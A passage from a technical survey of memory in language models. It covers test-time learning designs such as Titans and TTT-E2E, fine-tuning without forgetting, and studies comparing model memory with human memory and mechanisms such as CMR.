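Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, replaced the matrix with a small neural network and the addition with a learning rule. The network has to produce a token's value when given its key. Its error is

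$$\ell(M_{t-1}; x_t) = \lVert M_{t-1}(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2$$

and after each token its weights change as follows:

$$S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t G_t, \qquad M_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,M_{t-1} + S_t$$

- $x_t$ is the vector for the current token. The model multiplies it by matrices $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_Q$, which it learned in ordinary training, to get the key $k_t$, the value $v_t$ and the query $q_t$.
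- $M_t$ stands for the small network and its weights after token $t$.
- $G_t$ is the gradient of the error $\ell$ for the current token, the direction in which changing the weights would increase the error fastest. A large gradient means the pair doesn't fit what the network already holds. Titans uses this as its measure of surprise, so the word has a different meaning here than in EM-LLM.
- $\theta_t$ sets how strongly the current token changes the weights.
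- $S_t$ is the change itself. It includes part of the previous change, with $\eta_t$ setting how much. This is the momentum.
- $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the network forgets. At 0 it keeps everything, and at 1 it erases its earlier contents.

The model computes $\theta_t$, $\eta_t$ and $\alpha_t$ for each token. To read the memory, it passes $q_t$ through the network without changing any weights.

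The smallest case is a network with a single weight $w$ that multiplies its input. The weight starts at 0 and has to store the pair $k = 1$, $v = 1$, with $\theta = 0.25$, $\eta = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. The first gradient is $2(0-1) = -2$, so the change $S$ is 0.5 and $w$ becomes 0.5. If the same pair comes again, the gradient is only $-1$. The new change is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.5$, and $w$ becomes $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.95$. The network now returns nearly the right value. If the changes then stopped but forgetting continued at the same rate, $w$ would fall to about a third of this value after ten more tokens.

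After a surprising remark, the gradient can shrink within a few tokens, even though the details that follow may matter most. Momentum keeps the changes to the memory large for a little longer. When Behrouz and colleagues removed momentum, accuracy on a long-text test fell from 92.7% to 87.1%. When they removed the forgetting term instead, it fell to 85.6%.

Titans combines this memory with ordinary attention over a short window. In the version that did best on long texts, the model reads a segment, retrieves vectors from the memory, and applies attention to both together. The output of attention then updates the memory. This version scored 95% or more on all three variants of a test that hides an item in 16,000 tokens of text. Three earlier models with fixed-size memories scored 0 on the hardest variant.

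Behrouz and colleagues also report results beyond two million tokens, but their largest model had 760 million parameters, and they hadn't released their code when the paper appeared. In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt the design from the description and had to guess at several details. The memory module usually helped, though the full system did not always beat older models. They also froze the rest of the model and let only the memory learn from new text. After 50 passes through the data, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place. This suggests that the memory and the rest of the model have to learn to work together, but it is weak evidence about larger versions because the test used a very small model that read news in chunks of about 32 tokens.

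### Learning from the text by predicting it

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, used a simpler learning signal. Their model, TTT-E2E, keeps training on the text it is reading, with the same task as in its original training, which is to predict the next token. After every batch of $b$ tokens it takes one step:

$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{t \in \text{batch } i} \nabla \ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

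Here $W_i$ are the changeable weights after batch $i$, $\ell_t$ is the prediction error on token $t$, and $\eta$ is now the step size. With batches of about 1,000 tokens, the model takes 128 steps over a text of 128,000 tokens. Attention covers only roughly the last 8,000 tokens.

Only the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the model change. These layers process each token separately after attention has mixed in information from other tokens. Each layer that changes is paired with a fixed one that protects knowledge from the original training. The starting weights also have to be prepared for these updates. During the original training, the developers ran the same update steps on every training text, measured the error along the way, and adjusted the starting weights to reduce it. In a small demonstration, the updates hardly helped without this preparation.

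A TTT-E2E model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 164 billion tokens, predicted text slightly better than a model with full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens, and ran 2.7 times as fast at 128,000. At that length, however, it succeeded in finding a passkey only 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention.

TTT-E2E seems to have found the passkey only when it lay in the last 8,000 tokens, where attention could reach it. In texts of 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, it found the passkey 46%, 24%, 13% and 6% of the time, and the chance that the passkey lay in those last 8,000 tokens was 50%, 25%, 12.5% and about 6%. A model with the same window and no memory did just as well. The weights had apparently picked up the style and subject of the text, which helps with prediction, but not an arbitrary number that appeared once. They could easily miss Ana's allergy,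 which also came up only once in a year of chats.

This is hard to reconcile with the high scores for Titans. Tandon and colleagues tested a related model with a similar design, rather than Titans itself, and it found the passkey 43% of the time at 16,000 tokens. The models differed in size, training and window, so only a direct comparison could show whether the results conflict.

Several papers add such memories to existing models. *MoNe* (2026) freezes the original model and updates a separate memory at each layer. *Titan-Llama* (2026) replaces a pretrained model's long-range attention with a neural memory, but leaves the effect of a larger memory as an open question. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) uses the prompt to calculate the change to the fast weights all at once, before the model starts its answer. *GradMem* (2026) falls between the two families. It keeps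 all the weights fixed, uses a few gradient steps to write a text into a set of memory vectors, and then answers questions without the original text.

### Changes that last

Titans and TTT-E2E change weights, but only for the text being processed. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) distinguishes these fast weights from the slow weights, which stay fixed while the model is in use. *ATLAS* (2025), which develops the Titans design further, uses the term "test time memorization" instead of "training" because typically nothing carries over once the memory is cleared. This kind of memory is closer to a compressed context window than to parametric knowledge, so a good score on a long document is not evidence that a model learns from one week to the next.

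In an ordinary model, the contents of attention change with every token, and the feed-forward weights never change after training. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) tries to fill the gap between these extremes with Hope, a model whose memory blocks update at different rates. Fast blocks adapt quickly but soon lose what they held, while slow ones keep it longer and can partly restore it. This resembles the theory of complementary learning systems, though the paper deals only with consolidation during or soon after learning, not with replay during sleep. The tests include learning a new language and answering questions about a new collection of texts. The paper describes its models as proofs of concept.

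A more direct way to make information last is to fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on new material. The main obstacle is catastrophic interference, which papers on language models usually call catastrophic forgetting. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), fine-tuning all of a model's weights on new facts lowered its score on NaturalQuestions, a set of general knowledge questions, by 89%. Fine-tuning with LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, lowered the score by 71%.

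Their alternative uses memory layers, which contain many slots, and each token activates only a few of them. The researchers updated only the slots that the new fact activated more strongly than ordinary training text did. The model learned as many new facts, and its score on the older questions fell by only 11%. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added such layers to existing models and also found little forgetting, whereas full fine-tuning badly damaged performance on grade-school mathematics. An 11% loss is still large if it recurs with every update, and neither result shows what happens after hundreds of updates.

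A provider could also train a small LoRA module for each user, so that Tomás's preferences would be stored in his own module. A related method, Temp-LoRA, trains a temporary module on one long text so that the text is no longer needed. *Latent Context Compilation* (2026) reports that putting a text into weights this way often damages a model's general ability to follow instructions, and that switching between texts is inefficient. Both problems would probably affect personal modules too. Switching would matter because a service with millions of users would have to load the right weights for each one.

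Researchers have tested few of these designs at the size of current commercial models. The largest Titans model had 760 million parameters, the largest TTT-E2E model had 3 billion, and *Select-TTT* used a model with 4 billion. Simpler relatives of Titans have the best claim to large-scale use. Tandon and colleagues note that Nemotron-H uses one called Mamba 2 and Kimi Linear uses another called Gated DeltaNet. Both memories help a model process a long input but do not by themselves carry anything over to the next session.

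### The designs compared

Deleting a single item is hard in some designs. In a store of keys and values, software could remove the vectors for "Ana is allergic to nuts" if it had recorded their position. But the model computed the vectors of later tokens while attending to that sentence, so they may still contain information from it. A fact stored in the model's weights has no position, so software can't remove it this way.

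| Design | Capacity | Cost per query | Forgetting | Can a person read and delete one item? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project text file | What fits in the context window beside the task | Processing the whole file | Only when someone edits the file | Yes |
| Generative Agents | Disk space | Scoring every entry, then reading the best | Old entries stay but rank lower | Yes, but reflections based on it remain |
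| MemGPT | Disk space, plus a small notepad in the window | An extra model run for each search | Summaries lose detail; full messages remain | Yes, but summaries may repeat it |
| HippoRAG | Disk space | Extracting names from the question, then a graph search | None built in, but extraction can miss facts | Yes, if the passage and its graph links both go |
| LycheeMemory V2 | Disk space | One model call to plan the search, then ordinary searches | Keeps old records but prefers recent ones | Yes, if the original exchange goes too |
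| Memorizing Transformers | Up to 262,000 tokens in tests | A search for every token at one layer | Drops the oldest pairs; empties for each document | Not readable; deletion may leave traces |
| EM-LLM | Disk space, about 490 GB per million tokens | A search at every layer | Keeps everything, but may not retrieve it | Not readable; deletion may leave traces |
| Titans | Fixed by the size of the memory network | The same at any text length | Forgetting term and interference | No |
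| TTT-E2E | Fixed by the size of the changeable layers | The same at any text length | Loses exact details | No |
| Hope | Fixed by the size of its memory blocks | A pass through the blocks, plus updates | Fast blocks lose information first | No |
| Sparse memory layers | Fixed number of slots | Looking up a few slots | An 11% drop on older questions in one test | No |
| LoRA module for one user or text | Fixed by the size of the module | No search, but the right module has to be loaded | Can damage general abilities | No, but someone can delete the whole module |

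## Do models remember and forget as people do?

Several of these designs borrow an idea from psychology, but the systems may not remember what a person would or make the same mistakes. More than 140 years of research on human memory have produced standard tests, and researchers now give some of them to language models. In most of these studies, the material stays in the model's context window throughout, so the results are weak evidence about memory across sessions.

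### Ten tasks for people and models

In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models. They did this because developers use models as stand-ins for users when training or testing an assistant, and a model that remembers everything is a poor stand-in for a user such as a student.

In the digit span task, participants saw digits one at a time and had to repeat the series, which grew longer until they failed. In other tasks, they repeated digits backwards, spotted repeated words, or answered questions about a 600-word text or a map. The text and map disappeared before people answered, but the models could still attend to them in the basic version of the test.

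People repeated 6.88 digits on average, while every model repeated 20, the longest series in the test. Wang and colleagues describe the models' memory as near-perfect on all ten tasks, but their tables contain exceptions. Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, repeated only about nine digits backwards. One version of Qwen3 scored zero on a task that involves judging whether each letter matches an earlier one, probably because of how it formatted its answers, since it scored 85% under another set-up.

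### Measuring the difference

To compare whole groups of scores and not just averages, Wang and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. If each group's scores form a pile of earth along a scale, it is the work needed to shovel one pile into the shape of the other. They first divided the scores by the range of possible scores, so that the distance lies between 0 and 1:

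$$W_1(X,Y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} |F_X(t) - F_Y(t)|\,dt, \qquad \text{humanlikeness} = 1 - W_1$$

$X$ contains the people's scores and $Y$ the model's. $F_X(t)$ is the share of people who scored $t$ or less, and $F_Y(t)$ is the share of the model's runs that did.

Suppose three people have digit spans of 5, 7 and 9, and a model reaches 20 in each of three runs. To match the model's scores, the human scores would have to rise by 15, 13 and 11 digits, an average of 13. On a scale from 0 to 20, that is a distance of 13/20 = 0.65, so humanlikeness is 1 − 0.65 = 0.35. The actual humanlikeness for digit span was 0.32 for all nine models.

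This measure can give a fairly high score to a model that doesn't recall digits as people do. A model that recalled no digits would be only 7 digits away from the same three people on average, which gives it a humanlikeness of 0.65. A model that recalled exactly seven every time would score 0.93, although people differ a good deal from one another. Both cases occurred in the experiments, as the next set of results shows.

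### Answering from four notes

Asking the models to imitate people had little effect. Eight of the nine still repeated 20 digits when told to simulate a participant in a psychology experiment, and five still did so when also told that people have limited memory and make mistakes. GPT-5.4 became more humanlike when its prompt included five real participants' responses on the same task, but responses from a different memory task hardly helped.

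Wang and colleagues then built an agent that had to forget because it could store only four labelled notes. They chose this limit because many psychologists think that people can hold about four "chunks" in working memory. The agent first read the material and wrote, replaced or deleted notes. A separate call to the model then had to answer from the notes alone. The researchers also instructed the agent to put only one to three items in a note when it had to repeat a sequence, and to accept that the rest would be lost.

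| Task (highest score) | People | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, four notes | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, four notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit span (20) | 6.9 | 20 | 19 | 20 | 0 |
| Reverse digit span (20) | 5.9 | 20 | 12 | 9.1 | 0 |
| Word recognition (100) | 34.5 | 100 | 19.2 | 42.1 | 18.9 |
| Order of events in a story (10) | 8.0 | 9.8 | 8.6 | 9.2 | 6.7 |
| Facts from a passage (10) | 7.1 | 10 | 9.5 | 10 | 7.6 |

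The notes raised GPT-5.4's average humanlikeness over the ten tasks by 0.12, while the reminder about limited memory raised it by 0.01. For a small Qwen3 model, the gains were 0.25 and 0.07. But some of the improvement comes from the flaw in the measure. With four notes, Llama 3 8B could not repeat a single digit, yet its humanlikeness on digit span rose from 0.32 to 0.68. Stronger models largely got around the limit. Four notes with three digits each hold 12 digits, but GPT-5.4 repeated 19 and Claude Opus 4.6 repeated all 20, so they presumably put more in a note than the instructions allowed.

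The kinds of errors differed too. On digit span, 55% of people's wrong answers had the right number of digits, compared with 87% for models given the reminder about limited memory. Those models' wrong answers often repeated the whole series with one or two wrong digits in the middle. The four-note agent tended to give the first few digits and stop. After one wrong digit, the next was also wrong 71% of the time for people, 56% for models with the reminder and 94% for the agent.

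### Interference and false recognition

Other experiments start from known human errors. If Tomás learns that Ana has been in the kitchen, the garden and the hall, he will take longer to confirm any one of these facts than if he had learned only that one. Psychologists call this the fan effect, where the "fan" is the number of facts linked to the same person or place.

Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, tested for the fan effect, mainly in GPT-4.1. The model read a list of facts about who was in which place, then had to accept facts from the list and reject new combinations of the same people and places. With 32 facts, accuracy fell from 99% when each person and place appeared once to 92% when each appeared twice. This matches the direction of the effect in people, though the study measured accuracy and the human effect usually appears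 as slower responses.

A larger experiment used invented objects and places with fans from 1 to 20. The model's hit rate for facts it had read was 97% at fan 1 and 99% at fan 20, but the share of new combinations it wrongly accepted rose from 17% to 53%. In one older experiment with people, such false alarms rose from 9% at fan 1 to 22% at fan 4, and hits did not fall consistently. In another, false alarms rose and hits fell.

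The pattern bears on the explanation. In ACT-R, a long-standing theory of human cognition, the strength of the link from a cue $j$ to a stored fact is

$$S_j = S - \ln(\text{fan}_j)$$

so a fan of 20 weakens each link by about 3 compared with a fan of 1, and the evidence for studied facts should drop. In GPT-4.1 it didn't. The evidence for new combinations rose instead, which fits theories where an item seems familiar if its parts match many stored items. The length of the context also mattered. Earlier questions stayed in the window, and false alarms went from 13% in the first part of the test to 65% in the last.

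It is doubtful that list length affects GPT-4.1's memory as it affects people's. The model's accuracy fell somewhat unevenly as the list grew from 32 to 40 facts, and Cao and colleagues count this as a human-like result because people recall less from longer lists. But their task tested recognition rather than recall, and they note that list length has little or no effect on human recognition in carefully controlled experiments, so by that standard the model differs from people.

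The test for false recognition uses lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "tired", that leave out the obvious word "sleep". According to *Can an LLM dream?* (Zou, 2026), people in the best-known experiment claimed to have seen the missing word about as often as words that were on the list. GPT-4.1 accepted the missing word 11% of the time and other new words 5% of the time. It recognised every studied word, regardless of the word's position in the list. Cao and colleagues call the result highly consistent with the human one, which seems generous given that the effect was much smaller in the model. The two smaller models they tested rejected every missing word.

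*The Price of Meaning* (2026), which tested several kinds of memory, offers a likely reason for the difference. It found no false recognition in language models that could check the exact words in their context window, whereas people have no such record to check. Embeddings alone give results much closer to people's. In *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026), the missing word's embedding was so close to those of the listed words that a simple similarity threshold accepted the word 58% of the time, compared with about 55% for people.

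That near match depends partly on the threshold, which the researchers set just high enough to reject all unrelated words. The match also doesn't imply that an assistant with an embedding search will have false memories. If Tomás asks whether he ever mentioned almonds, the search may return the note about Ana's nut allergy, but the model can still check the note, which doesn't mention almonds. A program that answered "yes" whenever it found a similar enough note would wrongly say that he had.

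### Predicting what people will remember

People can also predict, with some success, what they will remember later. Psychologists call such a prediction a judgment of learning. In *Judgments of learning distinguish humans from large language models in predicting memory*, Huff and Ulakci (2025) asked 78 people to read pairs of sentences. The second sentence was always hard to parse, such as "Because Bill drinks wine is never kept in the house." The first sentence either fitted the second ("Bill has chronic alcoholism") or didn't ("Bill likes to play golf"). Participants rated how memorable the second sentence was and later tried to pick out the sentences they had seen. Three OpenAI models each rated the same sentences 100 times.

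People's ratings predicted their own later recognition, with a slope of 0.167 when the sentences fitted and 0.104 when they didn't. The models' slopes were between 0.013 and 0.045, and none was clearly different from zero. Huff and Ulakci conclude that the models lack this human ability, but their data don't quite establish that, because the models' confidence intervals include the human slopes. For GPT-4o with fitting sentences, the interval runs from −0.159 to 0.248.

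The comparison was also uneven because a participant might know that she had skimmed a sentence, whereas the models had to predict the memory of strangers. The models were given no examples, and all three are now more than two years old. The experiment tests knowledge of human memory, not whether the models remember anything.

Limiting a model's memory may help it predict what people will remember. Wang and colleagues had 100 people read easier and harder versions of fictional biographies, then answer questions without the text. Frontier models in their normal set-up predicted that readers would get everything right, so they couldn't tell which version was easier to remember. Llama 3 8B, limited to four notes, agreed with people on about 65% of pairs of documents, compared with 50% for guessing. Limiting memory did not consistently help other models.

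### Tests of added memory

The clearest comparison between an added memory and human data concerns EM-LLM, which splits a text into events and retrieves them during attention. Fountas and colleagues reported that its event boundaries resemble human ones. An early version of their paper, *Human-inspired Episodic Memory for Infinite Context LLMs* (2024), left the question of human-like recall biases to future work.

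*Evaluating Models of Naturalistic Episodic Memory* (Pink, Saxena and Toneva, 2025) tested whether EM-LLM could tell which of two passages came first in Agatha Christie's detective novel *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*. Ninety-seven people who had finished the book within the past 30 days made 990 judgments on 296 pairs of passages. Llama 3.1 8B processed the whole novel, about 94,000 tokens, and judged the same pairs.

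With full attention, the model did about as well as the people. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (Pink, Vo and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this similarity with the text still in context. With EM-LLM, which let the same model attend to the latest 4,096 tokens and up to 4,096 tokens of retrieved events, it did no better than chance. It failed even when it had retrieved the right events, and did well only when enough of a shorter excerpt fitted into the recent window. Pink and colleagues suspect that the retrieved events carry no information about their place in the book.

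So the version modelled on human episodic memory behaved less like people than the ordinary one. The test covers one book, one small model and one EM-LLM setting, and a design that also stored positions might do better. But it is good evidence that giving a model human-like event boundaries doesn't also give it human-like memory for order.

HippoRAG, the graph memory based on indexing theory, came somewhat closer to people in another comparison. *The Interference Gap* (2026) measured how well people, HippoRAG and a standard embedding search called DPR remembered items at different positions in a list of 20.

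| | First item | Tenth item | Last item |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78.3% | 52.1% | 84.7% |
| DPR | 89.2% | 61.4% | 68.3% |
| HippoRAG | 86.4% | 68.9% | 78.1% |

People and both systems did worst on items in the middle, but people did best on the last item and both systems did best on the first. *The Interference Gap* suggests that the embedding model gives extra weight to the start of a text. If so, the systems' pattern depends on how the software groups items into texts before it computes embeddings, a step with no obvious counterpart in people.

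Zou tested plain text notes over a longer period. An agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 went through ten simulated days of conversation, each about 130,000 tokens long, and rewrote its notes every night. To imitate forgetting, Zou limited the size of the notes, basing the limit on estimates that people can recall 10 to 25% of a day's details after one night. The limit allowed for 15% of a day's tokens after one night, falling to 6.5% after ten.

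The agent still answered 76% of the questions correctly at the end, and it did no worse on older material than on recent material. When its memory held only the most recent messages that fitted, it answered 14% correctly. A summary can hold far more than 15% of the facts in 15% of the tokens, so limiting the agent's memory to a human-sized amount of text did not make it forget as much as people do. After seeing a list of related words, the agent also never claimed to have seen a related word that was not on the list, even when it had only its notes.

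The agent responded to false details more as people do. In a separate set of runs, Zou altered details in 40% of the day's messages before every nightly rewrite, and final recall was 60% instead of 76%. When one message containing the answer had been altered and another was intact, the agent answered correctly only 40% of the time. People's reports of an event can also change after they hear a wrong detail about it. These results come from a single model and three conversation histories, and no people went through the same ten days.

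### What a fair test would need

Suppose Tomás and his assistant both read a list of twenty guests, with one dish for each, and answer questions about it a week later. By then, the list must no longer be in the assistant's context window, so that the assistant can rely only on its long-term memory. Both should read a similar amount of other material in between, because later material can interfere with earlier memories.

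The word lists have to be new to the model. In Zou's pilot runs, Claude Opus 5.5 could name the missing words in the classic lists, so Zou made new ones. Cao and colleagues used the published lists, which GPT-4.1 may well have known from training. The test also has to be hard enough that both people and models make errors. Zou's agent scored between 93% and 100% on recall of an ordered list and on the fan test, leaving almost no errors to compare.

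A total score wouldn't be enough, since Tomás and the assistant could each remember twelve dishes for quite different reasons. Psychologists also record the order in which people recall things. *Lost in the Middle* (2025), which applied such measures to small models, uses the probability of moving from item $i$ to item $i+t$:

$$\text{CRP}(t) = \frac{\text{number of moves from an item } i \text{ to item } i+t}{\text{number of times item } i+t \text{ was still available}}$$

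If Tomás names guest 8 right after guest 7 on six of the ten occasions when guest 8 was still available, the value for $t = 1$ is 0.6. An assistant that reads its notes from top to bottom would score close to 1.

To find out where the assistant lost a dish, the researchers could ask the question again with the original list in the context window, then with all the saved notes, and then with only the notes the search returned. Zou did part of this by asking the same questions in the evening, with the day's transcript available, and again the next morning. The nightly rewrite lowered the score by 8 percentage points.

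Finally, the developer of an external memory decides how much it forgets, so a match with people on one task may only reflect how the developer set it. A better test would choose the settings on one task and keep them unchanged for another. The four-note agent did badly by this standard. With Llama 3.3 70B, it repeated seven digits forwards, almost exactly the human average, but none backwards, while people managed about six.

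## Do models retrieve the past by the same mechanism as people?

A person and a model can get the same score, and even make the same mistakes, for different reasons. Several research groups have therefore compared the steps of retrieval: what acts as the cue, what the system compares it with, and what it retrieves. Like most of the behavioural tests, nearly all of this work concerns text in the context window.

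### What would count as a match?

Raccah, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Memory in humans and deep language models*, point out that many AI systems assume some link to human memory without stating or testing it. They ask for explicit linking hypotheses, meaning claims that a particular component of an AI system corresponds to a well-defined part of cognition. Such a claim has to be precise enough to predict human data. "The vector store is the model's hippocampus" is too vague for that, but "people remember the words to which a model assigns low probability" can be checked against what people recall.

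They tested that second claim with GPT-2, a model from 2019. Fifty people listened to a 965-word story and fifty others didn't. Both groups then guessed words in the story from the few words before them. The gap between the groups shows how much memory helped with each word. GPT-2's surprise explained 17% of the variation in this gap, and the surprise of larger versions explained only 11 to 13%. This is weak support for designs such as EM-LLM, which uses surprise to decide where an event ends. Attention weights did worse, with no relation to human memory in most of the layers tested and an extremely weak one in layer 11. But this tested whether attention predicts what people store, so attention could still resemble the way people retrieve it.

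### Keys and values in the brain

Attention finds earlier text by comparing a query with keys and then mixing the matching values. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, argue that the brain also keeps the two apart. Their comparison is the index of a book, which helps a reader find a subject but contains none of the text about it. They write retrieval in a general form:

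$$\hat v = \sum_n \alpha_n v_n, \qquad \alpha = \sigma\big(S(K, q)\big)$$

$S$ scores how well the query $q$ matches each key in $K$, and $\sigma$ pushes the scores apart. If $S$ is a scaled dot product and $\sigma$ is softmax, an exponential weighting, the formula becomes a language model's attention formula. If $\sigma$ leaves the scores unchanged, the formula becomes the simple matrix memory that Titans developed from. The brain could build such a matrix by strengthening the connections between neurons that fire together.

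Suppose Tomás thinks of "dinner with Ana", and two stored dinners match with scores of 4 and 2. If $\sigma$ leaves the scores unchanged, he recalls a blend of the two dinners, weighted two to one. Softmax gives the better match 88% of the weight. Taking only the best match would return a single, unmixed memory, but when two scores are close, a little noise could make it the wrong one.

Gershman and colleagues update the older indexing theory by proposing that the hippocampus stores the keys and the neocortex stores the values. Some of their evidence comes from rats that had learned to expect a shock in one box. A day later the rats froze only in that box, but after a week they also froze in a different one. Briefly returning them to the original box restored the distinction, except in rats with a damaged hippocampus. On the key–value account, this reminder activates the key for one particular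 memory, and the rats with hippocampal damage have lost the keys.

People can feel that they know an answer before they can produce it, and this feeling predicts, imperfectly, whether they will recognise the answer later. In one study, people could say that a question was answerable faster than they could answer it. Gershman and colleagues suggest that the query has matched a key in memory but the person hasn't yet retrieved the value stored with it. A transformer layer also scores how well a query matches each key, but it passes on only a blend of the values, so the feeling of knowing has no obvious counterpart in attention.

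The formula is probably too general to settle much. It also covers Hopfield networks, an older kind of memory network in which keys and values are identical, and Gershman and colleagues note that any linear layer trained by gradient descent is equivalent to a key–value memory. With so many systems fitting the formula, the brain's fit isn't very informative. The case for a shared mechanism depends more on the specific claims that keys are separate from values and that the keys are in the hippocampus. How neurons would carry out the full scheme is still unknown.

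### A context that drifts

Psychologists already had a detailed theory of how one memory leads to the next. In a free recall experiment, people study a list of words and then name them in any order. After naming one word they tend to name another from nearby in the list, more often a later one than an earlier one. The context maintenance and retrieval model (CMR) explains both tendencies with a mental context that changes a little with each item:

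$$c_i = \rho\, c_{i-1} + \beta\, x_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the context after item $i$, $x_i$ is what the item contributes, $\beta$ sets how fast the context drifts, and $\rho$ keeps the length of $c_i$ at 1. The model binds each item to the context just before it.

Suppose Tomás hears the guests' names in the order Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan, with $\beta = 0.6$ and $\rho = 0.8$. If the names have nothing in common, contexts one step apart have a similarity of 0.8, those two steps apart 0.64, and those ten steps apart about 0.11. When Tomás recalls Ben, the context in which he heard Ben's name comes back, and it resembles the contexts bound to Ana and to Cleo. Ben's name is also part of every later context, including the one bound to Cleo, but of no earlier one, so recalling Ben cues Cleo more strongly than Ana.

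During recall the context follows a similar rule:

$$c_j = \rho' c_{j-1} + \beta'\big[(1-\gamma)\,x_j + \gamma\,\alpha_j\big]$$

The new term $\alpha_j$ is the restored study context of the item just recalled, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. Restoring this context lets a person jump back to an earlier part of the list.

### Attention heads that behave like CMR

In *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, Li, Benna and colleagues (2024) found a similar two-step process in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Suppose a text lists the four guests and the name "Ben" comes up again later. An attention head in one layer finds the earlier "Ben" and passes on its position. A head in a later layer, called an induction head, uses that position to find the next token, "Cleo", and makes it a more likely prediction. CMR likewise uses a word to retrieve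 the context in which it was studied, then uses that context to retrieve words bound to similar contexts.

Induction heads can also rely on each token already carrying information about the token before it, but this version is less like CMR. Li and colleagues traced the correspondence between induction heads and CMR step by step only for small two-layer designs. For 12 larger models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B, they compared attention patterns instead.

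They adjusted CMR's settings to fit each head's average attention at different distances from the matching token. For the 20 strongest induction heads, the mean squared error was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell-shaped curve with as many adjustable settings. The fitted drift rates were in a similar range to those from human recall. This is a decent fit, but CMR is flexible enough that it also fitted a head that attends mainly to the earlier copy of the same word, whereas a person who has just recalled "Ben" normally recalls a different name next. A good fit therefore means that some version of CMR describes the head, but that version may not describe people.

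To test whether these heads matter, Li and colleagues switched off the 10% that fitted CMR best and gave the models ordinary web text. They measured how much each model gained from context by comparing how well it predicted the 500th token and the 50th. Most models gained less with these heads off than with the same number of randomly chosen heads off. Li and colleagues warn that other heads can compensate for missing ones, and that the CMR-like heads may matter because of some other property.

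### The same equation in an older network

Salvatore and Zhang (2025), in *Sequence-to-sequence models with attention mechanistically map to the architecture of human memory*, derived a closer mathematical match for an older design, a recurrent network with attention. A recurrent network reads one item at a time and updates a single hidden state, much as CMR updates its context. This design also stores the state after each item and can use attention to access these states later.

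In CMR, the chance of recalling an item depends on how well its study context matches the current one. If we average the restored context over everything a person might have recalled, the result is

$$\mathbb{E}[\alpha_j] = \sum_i \frac{\exp(k\, c_{i-1}\cdot c_{j-1})}{\sum_{m}\exp(k\, c_{m-1}\cdot c_{j-1})}\; c_{i-1}$$

where $k$ sets how reliably the best match wins. This is attention over the study contexts. But the match holds only on average. On any one occasion CMR restores the context of the single item recalled, while attention returns a blend. The contexts also serve as both keys and values here, so the derivation gives no support to the claim that the brain keeps them separate.

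Salvatore and Zhang fitted the network and CMR separately to data from each of 171 people who had recalled 16-word lists. On held-out lists, the network matched people's recall at each list position, their choice of first word, and their moves from one word to the next more closely than CMR did. With less training data, CMR predicted better, as expected of a model with far fewer parameters.

They also removed attention from the network and compared it with ten patients who had damage to the medial temporal lobe, the region surgeons removed in H.M. The patients recalled fewer words than 16 healthy people and moved backwards through the list much less. Networks without attention also recalled fewer words, and they showed almost no preference for nearby earlier words at any stage of training.

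The parallel has two weaknesses. With the largest hidden state tested, removing attention did not significantly change how many words the network recalled. The intact network also showed human-like backward moves only early in training. Once fully trained, it started with the first word and recalled the list in order, as the best-performing version of CMR does but only a few people do.

### One head that restores a time code

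Pink and colleagues had 97 readers and Llama 3.1 8B judge the order of passages from *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, and also looked inside the model to see how it did this. They compared two explanations of how anyone knows which of two events came first. One is a stored signal of when each event happened. The other is inference from the story, for example that a murder has to come before its solution.

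They also gave the same pairs of 50-word passages to the larger Llama 3.1 70B. People and both models scored near chance when the passages were close together. Accuracy rose with distance, and the models reached 70% or more on passages far apart. The 70B model did better than people on passages 16,000 to 24,000 words apart.

The rise in accuracy with distance is, by itself, weak evidence about the mechanism. A reader whose estimate of each passage's position had a normally distributed error, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 30,000 words, would order two passages correctly 55% of the time when they were 5,000 words apart and 76% of the time when they were 30,000 words apart. Any noisy sense of position gives roughly this curve, whatever produces it. Pink and colleagues also list better agreement with people on individual pairs as future work, so the resemblance is in the averages.

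They next cut the novel into blocks of four sentences and shuffled the blocks, which destroyed the plot. Across four shuffled versions, neither model's accuracy changed significantly. Their accuracy evidently didn't depend on the plot, and it can't have come from remembering the published book from training. No one has comparable data from people, because it isn't feasible to have them read a whole shuffled novel.

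To look for a time signal, Pink and colleagues gave the models 60,000 random nouns. In each attention head, they found the direction along which the vectors for different passages varied most, and checked whether sorting the passages along it recovered their order in the text. They then tested the same direction, unchanged, on the shuffled novels and a transcript of the House of Commons. One head in each model stood out. When a passage reappears in the question, this head puts much of its attention on the original passage (64% in the 8B model, 39% in the 70B) and retrieves a value that shows how far into the text that passage was.

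The signal survived when the model's built-in encoding of token positions was turned off, and it was mostly absent from an untrained model, so the models seem to have learned it. As in CMR, recognising a passage restores something that the model stored with it. But CMR's context consists of the recent items themselves, while this signal is more like a marker of position in the text, and it works for nouns, speeches and a detective story alike.

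The interventions changed the head's output $o$ along the time direction $w$, and only while the model was processing the two passages in the question:

$$\tilde o = o + (\alpha - 1)(o \cdot w)\,w$$

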